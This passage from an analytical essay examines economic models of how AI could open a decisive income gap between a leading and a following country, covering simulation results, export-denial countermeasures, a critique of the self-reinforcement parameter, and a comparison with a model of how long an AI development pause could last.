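In 96% of the runs that reached a 100-fold gap, λx was positive, so the technology gap reinforced itself. The other 82 runs reached it through the slower feedback, almost all of them through income reinvested in hardware. Only two relied on learning from deployment without a hardware shortage, because runs that start without a shortage usually develop one as deployment grows. In a short essay also titled *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma puts the median time to a 100-fold gap at about 10 years with self-reinforcing technology and 14.5 years without it. The fastest runs took about three years.

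These shares depend on the range Sytsma chose for λx, so they should not be read as probabilities. Sytsma drew λx evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, which made technology self-reinforcing (λx > 0) in 62.5% of the draws, or about 2,500 runs. Of those runs, 78% reached a 100-fold gap. Of the roughly 1,500 others, about 5% did, and more than half converged. Someone who accepted all the other ranges but gave self-reinforcing technology a one-in-five chance would put the chance of a 100-fold gap at about 20%, compared with 51% across all Sytsma's runs.

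"Divergent" also covers some very mild outcomes. Between 16% and 38% of runs, depending on the head start and the speed of capital, diverged without reaching a 100-fold gap, and in these the leader was on average only 1.3 times as rich as the follower after 20 years. A six-month head start in the middle of Sytsma's range opens a gap of about 1.6-fold by itself, so the gap had probably shrunk in many of these runs. They count as divergent because the equations imply that the gap would eventually widen, though the follower's government could see no sign of this for decades.

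### What the follower could do

Sytsma also tested two kinds of countermeasure. In "full-stack denial", the follower restricts the leader's access to advanced computing and its supply chains, which slows both its research and its building of hardware. In "ecosystem containment", the follower uses technical standards, purchasing rules and similar measures to keep other countries from adopting the leader's AI. Sytsma took the runs that had reached 100-fold, started a countermeasure when the leader became five times as rich, and kept it going until year 20. The table shows how often the leader then failed to reach 100-fold:

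| Countermeasure | Self-reinforcing technology | Other runs |
|---|---|---|
| Weak denial | 3% | 30% |
| Medium denial | 6% | 68% |
| Strong denial | 12% | 93% |
| Strong containment | 1% | 19% |

In runs where strong denial didn't prevent a 100-fold gap, it delayed the gap by an average of 1.3 years when technology was self-reinforcing and 6.9 years when it wasn't.

With self-reinforcing technology, strong denial prevented about a quarter of the 100-fold gaps if it began early, compared with 12% if it began at a fivefold gap. Sytsma concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully. The results support this less clearly for the slower kinds of feedback, where tripling the strength of denial at a fivefold gap raised its success rate from 30% to 93%, and strong denial worked about equally well across the earlier starting points. These percentages also come from only about 80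 runs.

Denial has little effect on self-reinforcing technology partly because the reductions Sytsma chose are small. Even the strong version lowers λx by only 0.06, for example from 0.30 to 0.24. A policy that stopped the leader's research would have a much larger effect, though it is hard to see how a country with a fifth of the leader's income could impose one.

In the model, the countermeasures also do the follower no harm. In practice, the leader could retaliate, and a follower that cut its links with the leader would lose cheap imports and much of its chance to learn. Estimates of the losses from a split into two trading blocs suggest that the less advanced side would suffer more. A follower might still be able to use the countermeasures if, like the Netherlands with its chip-making machines, it supplied something the leader couldn't quickly replace.

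### How strong is the feedback?

The most important number in the simulations is the upper limit of 0.50 for λx, and its derivation has a problem. AI software has recently doubled in efficiency about every six months, or 1.4 log points a year. Sytsma uses an estimate that automating AI research would speed up this growth three- to sixfold. A fourfold speed-up would add 4.2 log points a year. Sytsma assumes that half of this increase matters for the economy's technology and that the leader keeps a quarter of that half, which leaves 0.53.

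But 0.53 is the log points the leader gains each year, whereas λx multiplies the existing gap. The two agree only when the log gap is 1, meaning that the leader's technology is 2.7 times as good. At a log gap of 4, a λx of 0.5 adds 2 log points a year, nearly four times the estimate. Self-reinforcing technology may well be possible, but the top of this range implies much more explosive growth than the evidence supports.

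*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* offers a more direct test, using a rough calculation based on a standard index of AI capability. In this calculation, progress would keep accelerating, with no growth in staff or computing, if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. The estimated gain since coding agents arrived is about 9%, and rising. While it stays below 15%, a country with better AI gets slower growth from the same inputs, so its lead would tend to shrink even if nobody copied it. For λx to be positive, the gain must exceed 15% by enough to outweigh copying.

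The same paper also warns that AI could rapidly get better at improving algorithms without improving as much at the rest of the economy's work. A leader might then have an explosive lead in AI research but a much smaller one in income. Sytsma's assumption that half of software progress carries over accounts for this only roughly.

There is some evidence that AI companies learn from deployment. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) found that training on users' follow-up messages made models better at following instructions without harming their other abilities. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) tracks 15 versions of a commercial chatbot. Its rate of mistaken refusals fell from 49% to 20% between the ninth and fifteenth versions, about six months apart. These improvements are useful, but they don't measure how much a country's technology gains if it uses more AI than its rival.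 User data can also spread. The training conversations in the first paper came from WildChat, a public collection that a follower could use too.

Sytsma says that β and ρ have no empirical precedent and gives both a range from 0 to 1. An ordinary learning curve would put β near the bottom of that range. If each doubling of experience cuts costs by 20%, the costs of a country that always produces twice as much as its rival stay 20% lower. In Sytsma's equation, with β at 0.5 and λx at −0.15, a country that always deploys twice as much AI as its rival ends up with technology ten times as good. β would have to be about 0.05 to match the learning curve.

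If β followed the learning curve in every run, a lead without self-reinforcing technology would fade in nearly all of them once hardware became scarce. AI might learn from use much faster than older industries did, since one system can learn from millions of users at once, but the slower routes to a decisive advantage depend on this faster learning.

### Trade and faster catch-up

The model leaves out trade in goods. Both blocs make the same single product, so there are none of the price effects that would reduce a 100-fold gap in output to a 32-fold gap in income when σ is 4. Sytsma notes that trade could also widen the gap, because a follower that can buy AI products has less reason to develop its own.

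Another missing force is catch-up that gets stronger as the gap grows. Sytsma acknowledges that it would turn endless divergence into a very large but finite gap. The Nelson–Phelps equation from earlier gives an idea of the size. Suppose the leader's self-reinforcement adds 0.5 times the log gap each year, and the follower copies with a catch-up speed of 5%. The technology gap stops growing where

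0.5 × x = 0.05 × (e^x − 1)

which is at x = 3.6, a ratio of about 37. If self-reinforcement adds only 0.15 times the gap, the ratio stops at about 7. Under the logistic equation, where catch-up growth has a ceiling, the gap would still widen forever. So the model's most dramatic outcomes depend on the same unsettled question as the older theory, namely how fast a country can copy when it is very far behind.

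### A race with a finishing line

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a leader and a follower to work out how long countries could safely pause AI development. Capability runs from 0, for AI that can automate machine-learning engineering, to 1, for AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The follower advances in two ways:

follower's progress = own research + δ × (leader's capability − follower's capability)

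In a simple case on a 100-point scale, the follower is 40 points behind, gains 1 point a month from its own research, and closes 10% of the gap each month by learning from the leader. It is currently advancing 5 points a month, so if the leader is moving at the same speed, the follower is eight months behind. But if the leader stops, the follower needs 16 months to catch up, because it has less to learn from the leader as the gap narrows and must cover the last part mostly through its own research.

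If the leader keeps moving at a steady speed, the gap settles at

(leader's speed − follower's own research speed) ÷ δ

If the leader speeds up from 5 to 10 points a month, the gap settles at 90 points instead of 40, but the follower's delay grows only from eight months to nine.

Gan's main scenario assumes that the follower starts six months behind and would need 12 months to catch a leader that stopped. Both figures come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. They imply that the follower closes 10.6% of the gap each month and initially gets 81% of its progress from the leader. Halving diffusion would lengthen the 12 months to about 15, so even a big improvement in secrecy would give the leader only about three more months. A follower's own resources can matter more. One that started six months behind with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4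 months without learning anything from the leader.

Progress also accelerates in this scenario, because better AI makes research more productive. Solving Gan's equations for a full-speed race shows the gap growing from about 0.06 at the start to about 0.65 eighteen months later, when the leader reaches 1. So feedback outruns diffusion, as in Sytsma's runs with self-reinforcing technology. Yet the follower's delay shrinks slightly, from six months to about five, and if the leader's progress ended at 1, the follower would catch up about ten months later. Sytsma's equations have no such limit, so a self-reinforcing lead never ends in them.

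The two models also have very different rates of diffusion. At Gan's rate of 10.6% a month, diffusion alone would halve a gap in six and a half months, while at the fastest rate in Sytsma's range it would take 2.3 years. The comparison is rough, because the gaps are on different scales and Gan's rate follows from assumed figures. Sytsma's range comes from studies of how quickly the value of research declines in ordinary industries. It may suit factories and robots reasonably well, but it looks slow for AI models, which other developers have recently matched within months.
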